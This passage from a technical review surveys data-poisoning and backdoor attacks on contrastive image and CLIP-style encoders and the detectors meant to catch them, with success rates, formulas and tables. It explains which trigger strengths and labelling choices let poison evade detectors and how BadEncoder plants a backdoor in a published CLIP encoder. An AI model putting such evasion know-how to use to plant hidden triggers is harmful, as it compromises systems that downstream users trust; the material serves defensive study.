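4. It applies the CLIP loss to the safe pairs only and continues to train on the images and captions of the rest separately. The safe set grows by one percentage point of the data with each pass.

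On the full CC3M, SafeCLIP reduced successful targeted poisoning from 15 of 16 images to none, and cut the ASR of four kinds of backdoor from 58–100% to at most 0.3%. Average accuracy rose slightly, and training took about 30% longer. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, however, the early steps no longer separated most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that SafeCLIP also puts more than 70% of the clean data in the risky set at that rate. The paper's method resembles RoCLIP but compares parts of the image with individual words of the caption, and its reported ASR is 0% in most cases.

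Training on images alone might expose SafeCLIP to attacks such as SSL-Backdoor, which need no false captions. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding triggers to images of the target class and keeping their true captions. SafeCLIP put 94.5% of these images in the risky set, where the encoder trained on them without captions, but the attack success rate with a linear probe was still 0%. They attribute this to the low poisoning rate (at most 0.15%), the augmentations, and a step that matches each image to a similar image instead of another view of itself.

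### Finding the poisoned pairs

Huang and colleagues search for poisoned images using a model that has already learned the backdoor. They train CLIP on the untrusted data, use the trained model to find suspicious images, remove those images, and train a new model on the rest.

The search relies on the poison being rare. Triggered images lie close together in feature space and far from everything else. In a random batch of 1,024 images at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, however, a poisoned image is the only one of its kind with a probability of $0.9999^{1023}$, or 90%. Its nearest neighbours in the batch are then clean images, and they are far away. One of the scores that Huang and colleagues use compares this distance with the same distance for the neighbours:

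$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$, $d_k$ is the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $k = 16$. A score well above 1 means the image lies in a much emptier region than its neighbours do.

With a ResNet-50, a poisoned image had a higher score than a clean one at least 98.7% of the time for every attack with false captions, and 97% of the time when the captions were true. Detection was less reliable with a vision transformer, but the developer can use a ResNet-50 to clean the data and then train any other model. Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four GPUs, not counting the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the first model.

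To be safe, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest scores by a refined version of this measure. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that means discarding about a thousand images for each poisoned one. Accuracy hardly changed, probably because many of the discarded images were useless anyway, such as notices that a picture is no longer available. They also tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on the same data:

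| Attack on CC3M | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, true captions | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Blended pattern | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Photo filter as trigger | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The older defences did much worse here than in their inventors' tests, where SafeCLIP stopped both blended patterns and targeted poisoning. The last row is based on a single image, which appeared in the data about 230 times, so it is weak evidence of how often targeted poisoning succeeds.

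The search also found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. CC3M contains 798 nearly identical pictures of birthday cakes, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a pattern from their model that made it match 92% of other images to that caption. A similar pattern worked on 99% of images for a public model that other developers had trained on a related dataset. An optimiser can sometimes find such a pattern even when there is no backdoor, so Huang and colleagues tried the same procedure with an ordinary class. The resulting patterns worked on only 45% and 13% of images.

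### The defences against poisoned text

Neither RoCLIP nor SafeCLIP stops ToxicTextCLIP. Yao and colleagues trained models with each defence on the same million pairs from CC3M. For the text triggers, they measured the share of triggered queries that returned a boat as the top result.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen photographs, false captions | 95.8% | 70.8% | 64.2% |
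| Word as trigger | 92.7% | 48.2% | 29.7% |
| Sentence as trigger | 98.7% | 91.2% | 61.0% |

SafeCLIP reduced the attacks most, but even at its best, the attacker still controlled more than a quarter of triggered queries. The 64.2% figure must be wrong, because no whole number of the 24 photographs gives that percentage. CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes a trained model, left the success rates of all three attacks above 70%.

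RoCLIP relies on false captions lying apart from the other captions of the target class early in training. ToxicTextCLIP selects and writes captions that lie near the centre of the class, which may be why this assumption fails. Better captions don't fully explain the attack's success, because the earlier method with existing captions also succeeded for a third of the photographs under RoCLIP and a quarter under SafeCLIP. Yang and colleagues had reported no successes against either defence on CC3M, but they trained for 24 passes with RoCLIP and 48 with SafeCLIP. Yao and colleagues trained for only ten, so the defences may not have worked at full strength.

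Huang and colleagues did not test their detector on text triggers. It scores each pair by the features of its image, and in ToxicTextCLIP's backdoor attacks the images are ordinary photographs of boats. A version that scored captions might find the trigger, but the published results don't show whether it would.

### Labels inside a contrastive loss

Supervised contrastive learning is another borderline case. It uses class labels to decide which images match. For an image $x_i$, let $S_i$ be the other images in the batch with the same label, including the second view of $x_i$ itself. The loss is

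$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i}\log\frac{\exp(s(x_i,x_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(s(x_i,x_k)/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, as before. If an attacker labels a triggered cat "bird", training pulls it towards every bird in the batch. The false label does the same job as in an ordinary classifier, even though the loss never asks the model to name a class.

True labels should help the attacker less. If a tenth of the bird images carry the trigger, about nine in ten of the other bird images that a triggered one has to match are clean, and the trigger doesn't help match them. When Saha and colleagues paired triggered images with clean ones in ordinary contrastive learning, the backdoor nearly disappeared. Poisoning with true labels may therefore be weaker here than SSL-Backdoor is on unlabelled images. Both predictions follow from the form of the loss and still need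 to be tested by experiment.

The loss is therefore a poor guide to whether this attack is supervised or contrastive. Kuniyilh and Machacy nevertheless classify Carlini and Terzis's attack as contrastive. Li and colleagues instead classify attacks by their poisoned data, which includes inputs and classes in supervised attacks but only inputs in contrastive ones. This criterion works for supervised contrastive learning but doesn't cover captions, because a caption can name a class without being one.

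A small change to their criterion makes it cover all these cases. The changed criterion distinguishes cases where an annotation links the trigger to the target from cases where only the content of the image does.

| Attack | Loss | What ties the trigger to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label poisoning | Supervised | False label |
| Clean-label poisoning | Supervised | True label |
| False labels in supervised contrastive learning | Contrastive | False label |
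| CLIP with false captions | Contrastive | False caption |
| CLIP with true captions | Contrastive | True caption |
| SSL-Backdoor, CTRL | Contrastive | Content of the image |

This grouping is useful to defenders because a false label or caption contradicts its image, and a defender can check for that contradiction, as SafeCLIP does. Unlabelled images have no label or caption to compare with the image. Results from Huang and colleagues also support the grouping. A detector designed for supervised backdoors ranked poisoned images above clean ones 97% of the time when the captions were false, but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when they were true. The loss, the patch and the type of network were the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues suggest that false captions written from a template give the model a strong, uniform signal, much as a class label does.

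The loss still determines where the backdoor ends up, and in CLIP, as in encoders trained on unlabelled images, it ends up in the encoder's features. But an experiment on how well CLIP backdoors survive fine-tuning cannot establish how well backdoors survive it in encoders trained on images alone, where no caption named the target.

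## How the two kinds differ inside the model, and which detectors fail

A developer who suspects poisoning can look for signs of it in the training data or in the trained model. Most of the known signs come from research on supervised backdoors. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, which Li and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, tested whether contrastive backdoors show the same signs. They mostly did not, and several detectors failed partly because of this. Some of the failures seem to have other causes, such as the type of trigger.

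### The same images with and without labels

Li and colleagues built both kinds of attack by adding a trigger to some training images. They chose the images at random from the target class, which made the supervised version a clean-label attack. One trigger was a 5 × 5 pixel patch in a random position, and another was the frequency pattern from CTRL. They also tried a trigger that differs from image to image, but only in supervised models and with false labels, because it worked poorly with true ones.

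The poisoning rate was 1% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. The supervised models trained for 20 passes through the data and the encoders for 500, so that both reached similar accuracy. With the frequency trigger, the attack success rates (ASR) were as follows:

| Dataset | Supervised | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
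| ImageNet-100 | 98.4% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% |

On ImageNet-100 the contrastive backdoors worked less than half the time, so any difference between the two kinds there may be partly due to the contrastive backdoors being weaker. Other teams found the attack even less effective. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) reran six contrastive attacks under the same conditions in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*. CTRL reached 97.9% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, but it was at chance with MoCo v2 and close to chance on ImageNet-100 with every method. The results from CIFAR-10 with SimCLR are therefore the most reliable, and most of the detector tests used that combination.

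Another drawback of the two larger datasets is that the poison takes up the entire target class at this poisoning rate, so the models were trained on no clean images of that class.

### How fast the loss on poisoned images falls

In the supervised models, the loss on images with the patch or the frequency trigger dropped almost to zero within the first few passes, well ahead of the loss on clean images. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at about the same pace with all three methods and on all three datasets.

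Negative pairs alone don't seem to explain this, because BYOL has no explicit negatives and its loss on poisoned images didn't fall noticeably faster either. In methods that do use negatives, the trigger makes two poisoned images in the same batch hard to tell apart, which could keep their loss high.

Li and colleagues also added a classifier to a backdoored SimCLR encoder and fine-tuned both on labelled data, with 50 clean images per class and 50 poisoned images of the target class. This time the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. The encoder already responded to the trigger, which made the poisoned images easier to learn, but the result is consistent with labels causing the difference.

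A defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning depends on this difference in speed. It sets aside the training examples whose loss drops fastest early on, then trains the model to do worse on them. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with the frequency trigger, setting aside 1% of the data (500 images). It caught 464 of the 500 poisoned images (92.8%) in the supervised attack but only 12 of 500 (2.4%) in the contrastive attack, compared with about five for a random selection.

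The defence caught 39.6% of the contrastive poison when it set aside 5% of the data, and 63.6% when it set aside 20%. Li and colleagues attribute this increase mainly to the low poisoning rate, but that can't fully explain it, because a random 5% of the data would contain about 5% of the poison at any poisoning rate. The loss carries some information about contrastive poison, but too little to be useful. A developer who discarded the 2,500 images in the 5% set would lose about 2,300 clean images and still train on about 300 poisoned ones.

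### Where the poisoned images lie

Many detectors assume latent separability, meaning that a model's internal features separate poisoned images from clean images of the same class. In the supervised models, the poisoned and clean images of the target class formed separate clusters even though they had the same label, but in the contrastive models the clusters overlapped heavily. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and measure it with the entanglement ratio.

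To compute the ratio, they treat the poisoned images as an extra class and draw equally many images from every class, including the extra one. They then take $m$ other clean images $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of the target class and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each in feature space. The ratio for a class $c$ is the average share of those neighbours that belong to $c$:

$$\text{ER}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{n_c(x_i)}{k}$$

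where $n_c(x_i)$ is the number of neighbours of $x_i$ from class $c$. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the poison makes eleven, so an encoder whose features had nothing to do with class would give each a ratio of about 9%. With a good encoder, most neighbours come from the target class itself. The ratio for the poison shows how far the poisoned images mix with the clean ones.

This ratio was about the same as for an unrelated class in the supervised models, but much higher in the contrastive ones. With MoCo on CIFAR-100 it was around 31%, about as high as the ratio for the target class itself, so a clean image had about as many poisoned neighbours as clean ones from its own class. That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the encoder had learned the class entirely from poisoned images, but the same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, where nine tenths of the class was clean, and with three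 other network architectures.

The overlap also appeared in earlier layers. Li and colleagues cut the encoder off at four depths and trained a classifier on the features at each cut. From the shallowest cut to the deepest, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and the ASR from 15.2% to 86.4%. They conclude that the encoder builds up its responses to the trigger and the content together. However, the backdoor seems to lag behind, since at the shallowest cut the classifier already recognised most clean images while the ASR was barely above chance.

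### Detectors that look for a separate cluster

Activation clustering divides the images of each class into two groups by their features and checks how well the division fits. A good fit suggests that one group is poisoned, and the defender removes the smaller one. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and the frequency trigger, the division fitted the target class less well than some clean classes, so the method didn't identify the right class. It failed even though Li and colleagues had given it the class labels, which a developer who trains on unlabelled images would not have.

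SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) refines this idea. It treats each image's features as the typical features of a class plus some individual variation, and looks for a class that fits better as a mixture of two types. While wrongly flagging 0.5% of clean images, SCAn found 63.0% of supervised poison with the frequency trigger and 28.0% of contrastive poison.

The gap was much smaller with the patch trigger. At a false positive rate of 2%, SCAn found 85.5% of the supervised poison and 76.7% of the contrastive poison. Even the lower figure is above the 68.0% of supervised poison it found with the frequency trigger. Overlapping features make poison harder for SCAn to find, but the choice of trigger mattered at least as much in this test.

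Fine-pruning is based on the assumption that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model and removes the least active neurons. In the supervised model, removing about 240 neurons from the last layer of the encoder cut the attack success rate (ASR) to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive models, the ASR and accuracy fell together, and the backdoor disappeared only when hardly any neurons were left. One would expect this if the trigger activates the same neurons as the target class.

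### Why a stronger trigger can fail

Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the trigger. In supervised models, a stronger frequency pattern raised the ASR quickly to about 100%, where it stayed. In contrastive models, the ASR rose to a peak and then collapsed. The size of the patch had a similar effect on CIFAR-10:

| Width of the patch in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
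| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The smallest patch gave a rate of about 10%, which is chance level, so it had no effect. The largest patches gave rates far below 10%, so they must still have had a strong effect. They probably made the model classify all images, including those of the target class, as some other class.

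Li and colleagues propose that a contrastive backdoor depends on two links. The trigger links poisoned images to one another and to any triggered image the attacker submits later, while the content links poisoned images to clean images of the target class. The first link fails if the trigger is too weak, and the second fails if the trigger is so strong that the encoder makes little use of the content.

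The simplified model behind CTRL, in which the trigger has a share $\alpha$ of a triggered image's features, can illustrate the trade-off. Assume that the features of the trigger and of the different classes all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between a poisoned bird and a clean bird is then

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2}}$$

and the similarity between a poisoned bird and a cat with the trigger is

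$$\frac{\alpha^2}{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2}$$

| Trigger's share $\alpha$ | Poisoned bird and clean bird | Poisoned bird and triggered cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

At a share of 0.2, the cat is far from the poisoned birds. At 0.8, it is close to them, but they are all now far from the clean birds, so a downstream classifier has no basis for labeling any of them as birds.

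Supervised training doesn't need the second link. The label already assigns the poisoned images to a class, and cross-entropy doesn't require images with the same label to have similar features. The model can learn one rule for the trigger and another for the content.

Two measurements support this account. As the frequency trigger grew stronger, the entanglement ratio in the contrastive models rose and fell much as the ASR did. Li and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the features of clean images and those of their triggered copies, which shows how much of the original content the triggered features still reflect. In the supervised model, the mutual information soon dropped to its minimum while the ASR stayed near 100%. In the contrastive models, it declined gradually, and the ASR peaked while some of the content remained.

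An attacker who poisons unlabelled images can't make up for a weak backdoor just by using a stronger trigger. The attack works only at moderate trigger strengths, where poisoned images still resemble the target class.

### Detectors that test the finished classifier

Some detectors examine the classifier itself and need no training data. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images from all other classes to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor. The method expresses the difference as an anomaly index and raises an alarm when the index is above 2.

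With the patch trigger, Neural Cleanse's anomaly index was 4.57 for the supervised model and 1.09 for a classifier built on the contrastive encoder. With the frequency trigger, it was 1.47 and 0.72. Only 4.57 is above the detection threshold, so Neural Cleanse missed the supervised backdoor with the frequency trigger, although Li and colleagues write that it detects supervised backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches for small patches, so it is poorly suited to finding a pattern that covers the whole image, however the model learned it.

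STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use by blending each image with several others and comparing the predictions. A clean image usually gives varying predictions, whereas a dominant trigger keeps forcing the same one. Against the contrastive frequency backdoor, STRIP detected 1.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%, so it did no better than chance. Li and colleagues report no result for the same trigger in a supervised model.

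For the patch trigger, false labels affected detection far more than the learning method did. At the same false positive rate, STRIP found 30.6% of triggered images after dirty-label poisoning, but it failed against both clean-label attacks, finding 2.4% in the supervised case and 0.8% in the contrastive case. On CLIP, a detector for supervised backdoors likewise worked when the captions were false but not when they were true.

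Backdoor defence via decoupling first trains the encoder without labels, so that false labels can't affect it. It then trains a classifier and discards the images on which the classifier has low confidence. The method doesn't help against contrastive poison, which takes effect during the label-free stage. The classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean ones.

### Learning method, trigger or label

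The patch allows the fairest comparison because the supervised and contrastive attacks used the same poisoned images. The backdoors may also have been about equally strong, since the attack success rate was 31.5% in the supervised model and 33.2% with SimCLR. However, the results for different patch sizes give 57.0% for SimCLR.

| Detector, on CIFAR-10 | Frequency, supervised | Frequency, contrastive | Patch, supervised | Patch, contrastive |
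|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, 1% set aside | 92.8% | 2.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| SCAn, 2% false positives | 68.0% | 28.0% | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| STRIP, 1% false positives | not reported | 1.1% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index (alarm above 2) | 1.47 | 0.72 | 4.57 | 1.09 |

The evidence is strongest for Anti-Backdoor Learning, where the gap between supervised and contrastive backdoors is very large with both triggers and is consistent with the measured losses. For Neural Cleanse, the learning method matters if the trigger is a patch. For SCAn, the size of the gap depends heavily on the trigger.

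SCAn also did poorly in later tests on contrastive poison. Chen and colleagues, who developed the Noisy Alignment attack, found that SCAn caught 11.5% of their poison on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2 and 28.7% with SimSiam, with almost no false positives. On ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, it flagged 3.7% of the poison and 4.9% of the clean images, which is worse than picking images at random.

At least one detector that examines features does work, however. Chen and colleagues also tried Beatrix, a detector from research on supervised backdoors that looks for unusual correlations among the features. On CIFAR-10 it ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 91% of the time for SSL-Backdoor and 99% of the time for Noisy Alignment, though the defender needed a trusted sample of 5% of the data. Li and colleagues' conclusion that contrastive backdoors, by their nature, make defences based on feature distributions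 ineffective now looks too broad.

### Supervised poison that mixes with clean images

Supervised poison doesn't always form a separate cluster either. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed two dirty-label attacks to avoid this separation. In both, the attacker controls only a small part of the training data. Some triggered images keep their true labels, so the trigger alone no longer predicts the label and the model must also use the image's content. The training triggers are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses at test time, which keeps the backdoor effective and scatters the poisoned images in feature space.

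With 150 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, or 0.3% of the data, the two attacks had success rates of 76.5% and 97.5%. Activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the mislabelled images. SPECTRE, the strongest of the study's four cluster-based detectors, removed 6.9% of them in one attack and none in the other. By comparison, it removed at least 96% of the poison in each of six older attacks.

Activation clustering also removed none of the poison in two of those older attacks, including the simple blended trigger from 2017, which SCAn missed too. But SPECTRE found almost all of the blended-trigger poison, so that poison did form a separate cluster. A failure of activation clustering is therefore weak evidence that poisoned and clean images overlap, including when the poison is contrastive.

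As Qi and colleagues added more triggered images with true labels, SPECTRE found less of the poison, but the ASR also fell, from 89.0% with no such images to 56.5% with 450. With around 1,000 mislabelled images, the attacks became much easier to detect, because the trigger was then so common that the model learned it strongly. Even with 150, the poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat. Attackers who control training had already made the two indistinguishable, but Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can do this with poisoned data alone.

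Supervised backdoors thus tend to show latent separability, but an attacker who knows this can weaken it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks (2023)* lists latent separability among several assumptions behind existing defences and argues that every defence must make some assumptions.

### Searching for dense groups

Poisoned images can lie among the clean images of the target class and still stand out if they are packed more tightly. Li and colleagues measured the average distance between images in a SimCLR encoder's features, within each clean class and among the triggered images, and rescaled the results so that the smallest became 0. The triggered images scored 0, while the ten clean classes all scored at least 0.56.

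They turned this into a filter that needs no labels. The developer trains an encoder on the suspect data, uses a standard clustering method called DBSCAN to find the densest groups of images, removes them and trains a new encoder on the rest. One setting is the minimum number of images that count as a group. The results on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR depended heavily on it:

| Poisoned images | Minimum group size | Poison missed | Clean images removed | ASR after retraining | Accuracy |
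|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 30 | 17 | about 5,000 | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 500 (1%) | 100 | about 100 | about 200 | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 30 | 30 | about 4,700 | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 100 | 55 | about 190 | 59.8% | 78.1% |

In the last row, the filter caught 97.8% of the poison, but the 55 images it missed were enough to create a backdoor that worked more than half the time, so a filter like this has to be almost perfect. OPTICS, a slower clustering method, came close. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it found 99.6% of the poison and removed no clean images, but it took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds.

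Dai and colleagues confirmed that triggered images cluster densely when a backdoor attack succeeds. They added a trigger to images from outside the target class and measured how much the similarity between those images' features increased. With CTRL on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity rose by 0.31 in SimCLR but by less than 0.01 in MoCo v2, where the attack had failed. It also hardly changed on ImageNet-100.

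SSL-Backdoor had an ASR of only about 13% with MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, but its trigger still raised the similarity by 0.05, compared with about 0.02 in models trained on other data. Dai and colleagues want to use this effect as a watermark so that a dataset's owner could prove that somebody had trained on it. Unlike the owner, a defender has to find the dense group without knowing the trigger.

The DBSCAN filter did less well in tests by Zhu and colleagues, who compared it with DIFT, their own density-based method, at a poisoning rate of 1%. After filtering and retraining, the ASR of CTRL was still 47% to 52% on CIFAR-10, 63% to 75% on CIFAR-100 and 37% to 49% on ImageNet-100. With DIFT, it was at most 5.3% on all three datasets. The filter's result for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, 47.4%, is close to the 43.8% that Li and colleagues got with the larger group size, so a smaller group size might have lowered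 the ASR but removed more clean images. DIFT does more than filter and uses some trusted images, but both methods rely on the density of the poisoned images, and DIFT's results suggest that density is a good signal when the defender uses it carefully.

### Pruning by sensitivity

Li and colleagues also tested a form of pruning that needs no data. Instead of looking for idle neurons, it looks for sensitive ones. For each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same feature), it uses the channel's weights to calculate an upper bound on how strongly a small change in the input can change the output. Channels that respond to a trigger tend to have a high bound. In layer $k$, the method removes every channel whose bound is greater than

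$$\mu_k + u\,\sigma_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average bound in that layer, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation and $u$ is a number that the defender chooses. A smaller $u$ removes more channels.

On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and the frequency trigger, pruning with $u = 2.4$ reduced the ASR from 98.3% to 14.3% and accuracy from 82.1% to 80.4%. Fine-pruning had failed on the same kind of backdoor, probably because the neurons that respond to the trigger are also active on clean images, although they can still be unusually sensitive.

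Values of $u$ from 1.8 to 6.5 worked for the supervised backdoor, but only values from 2.2 to 3.0 worked for the contrastive one. The defender can't measure the ASR without knowing the trigger, so Li and colleagues suggest lowering $u$ step by step and stopping where accuracy starts to drop sharply. This requires some labelled test images, although the pruning itself requires none.

Pruning can also weaken a backdoor that survives an imperfect filter. When the filter missed about 100 poisoned images and left an ASR of 43.8%, pruning the retrained encoder reduced the ASR to 12.6%. Zhu and colleagues tested the same combination and found a similar improvement on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, where the ASR fell to 13.1%. The combination was less effective elsewhere, leaving an ASR of 28% for BYOL on CIFAR-10, 30% to 35% on CIFAR-100 and 19% to 28% on ImageNet-100.

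### Checking single inputs

Someone who downloads a finished encoder cannot filter its training data, but can check each image before relying on the image's features. DeDe does this by training a decoder to rebuild images from their features. If the encoder gives a triggered image of a cat the features of a bird, the rebuilt image should not match the original. In tests by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, DeDe ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one 82% of the time for SSL-Backdoor and 87% of the time for Noisy Alignment. On ImageNet-100, the figures were 52% and 58%, where 50% is chance.

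*DEFUSE (2026)* develops this idea with public image generators such as Stable Diffusion. It compares the meanings of the original and rebuilt images, and the defender doesn't need to know the training data or the type of attack.

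## Whether contrastive backdoors survive fine-tuning

Whether a backdoor in an encoder survives fine-tuning depends on what the victim trains. Many victims freeze the encoder and train only a new classifier on its features. Others adapt the model to a new task with full fine-tuning, which also updates the encoder. A defender may also fine-tune a model specifically to remove a backdoor, with a loss or learning rate chosen for that purpose. Encoder backdoors have a reputation for surviving fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a new dataset may not remove a contrastive backdoor, but a backdoor that survives one of these kinds of training may not survive another.

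### A new classifier on a frozen encoder

A frozen encoder keeps its backdoor by definition, so the only question is whether the new classifier is affected by it. Suppose the encoder $f$ gives a triggered image $x^{\star}$ exactly the same features as some ordinary image $r$. Then

$$g(f(x^{\star})) = g(f(r)) \quad \text{for every classifier } g$$

and no training of $g$ can separate the two images. In practice the features are similar rather than identical, so a classifier could in principle tell them apart. Clean training data gives it no reason to, because the trigger does not appear there.

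Li and colleagues trained encoders on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and then trained classifiers for CIFAR-100 on top of them, and also did the reverse. The two datasets have different classes, so the original target class no longer exists and the attack success rate (ASR) has no clear meaning. They measured instead how many percentage points of accuracy the trigger cost. Since the models differed a lot in accuracy, it helps to divide this loss by the clean accuracy:

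$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on triggered images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}$$

| Encoder's data → classifier's data | Encoder trained with | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Labels | 46.7% | 32.4 | 69% |
| | SimCLR | 53.3% | 35.2 | 66% |
| | BYOL | 60.7% | 44.3 | 73% |
| | MoCo | 55.7% | 41.4 | 74% |
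| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | Labels | 15.1% | 7.9 | 52% |
| | SimCLR | 30.1% | 26.2 | 87% |
| | BYOL | 32.1% | 23.4 | 73% |
| | MoCo | 28.3% | 23.6 | 83% |

From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the supervised backdoor transferred about as well as the contrastive ones. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 it did less damage, but it may have been weaker from the start. If this experiment used the frequency trigger, as most of the paper does, the supervised backdoor was much weaker than SimCLR's on CIFAR-10 before the transfer, but almost as strong on CIFAR-100. The difference in relative losses in the lower half of the table may therefore reflect how strong the original backdoors were and have little to do with the learning method.

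The relative loss also understates the damage on CIFAR-10. The four classifiers there got between 14% and 18% of triggered images right, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so their accuracy could not have fallen much further.

The table has no row for an unpoisoned encoder, and a trigger that alters the whole image might lower accuracy even without poisoning. However, Li and colleagues observed that most triggered images were assigned to a single wrong class, which points to a backdoor rather than general damage. They suspect that this class lies close to the original target class in feature space. After such a transfer, the attacker can still cause errors but can no longer choose which class the model predicts.

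A new classifier trained on a backdoored model's features is sometimes not vulnerable to the backdoor. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis tested their poisoned CLIP-style models as zero-shot classifiers and with a linear probe trained on 50,000 ImageNet images. In targeted poisoning, the probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. With backdoors, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when the probe was not, and Carlini and Terzis left the explanation to future work.

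One possible reason is that false captions pull the features of triggered images towards those of the captions. A zero-shot classifier compares image features with text features, so the backdoor affects it directly. A linear probe learns its boundaries from image features alone, so it may not assign triggered images to the attacker's chosen class. Whatever the reason, a developer who tests an encoder with a linear probe and finds no backdoor can't conclude that zero-shot use is safe.

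### BadEncoder

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), the best-known attack on frozen encoders, is a model-release attack rather than a training-data poisoning attack. The attacker either supplies an encoder or downloads, alters and republishes someone else's. The attacker has unlabelled images and at least one reference image $r$ of the target class, but no access to the downstream classifier's data or training.

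The attacker starts from a clean encoder $f$ and trains an altered version $f'$ to meet three conditions:

- $f'(x^{\star}) \approx f'(r)$, so that every triggered image gets the features of the reference image.
- $f'(r) \approx f(r)$, so that the reference image still looks like a member of its class.
- $f'(x) \approx f(x)$ for clean images $x$, so that accuracy does not suffer.

The attack thus directly optimises for the situation in which no classifier on a frozen encoder can help. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, another ten-class photograph dataset, the ASR was 99.7%. With a clean encoder, the classifier assigned 10.4% of triggered images to the target class, about chance. Clean accuracy was practically unchanged at 76%. Jia and colleagues also altered the image encoder of OpenAI's published CLIP model and reached an ASR of at least 99.3% on all three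 tasks they tried, both with trained classifiers and in zero-shot use.

The attacker's images don't need to resemble the encoder's training data. When Jia and colleagues used photographs of food to alter the CIFAR-10 encoder, the attack success rate was still between 85% and 98%. The reference image matters much more. They tried three pictures of trucks, one at a time, and got success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. In the two failures, the downstream classifier had misclassified the reference picture, and the triggered images presumably went to the same wrong class. When they used all three together, the success rate was 99.2%.

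### When the victim trains the encoder too

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, repeated BadEncoder but updated the whole model instead of only the classifier. For the encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to STL-10, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 12.7% after one pass through the clean data, close to the 10.4% that Jia and colleagues had measured for a clean encoder. The pass took 0.004 GPU-hours, or about 14 seconds. Sha and colleagues call this defence free because people who adapt an encoder often fine-tune all of it anyway for better accuracy.

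Sha and colleagues' version of BadEncoder was unreliable. With an encoder trained on STL-10 and a classifier for CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was 0.2% even with the encoder frozen, whereas Jia and colleagues had reported 98.5% for the same pair of datasets. A poorly chosen reference image could explain the gap. Sha and colleagues also tested no other attack on encoders, so their conclusion that full fine-tuning removes almost all encoder backdoors is too broad.

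The result is still informative because Kumar and colleagues' analysis of linear networks did not settle whether training on clean data would change an encoder's response to a trigger. In this real network, training on clean images was enough to remove the association between the trigger and the target class.

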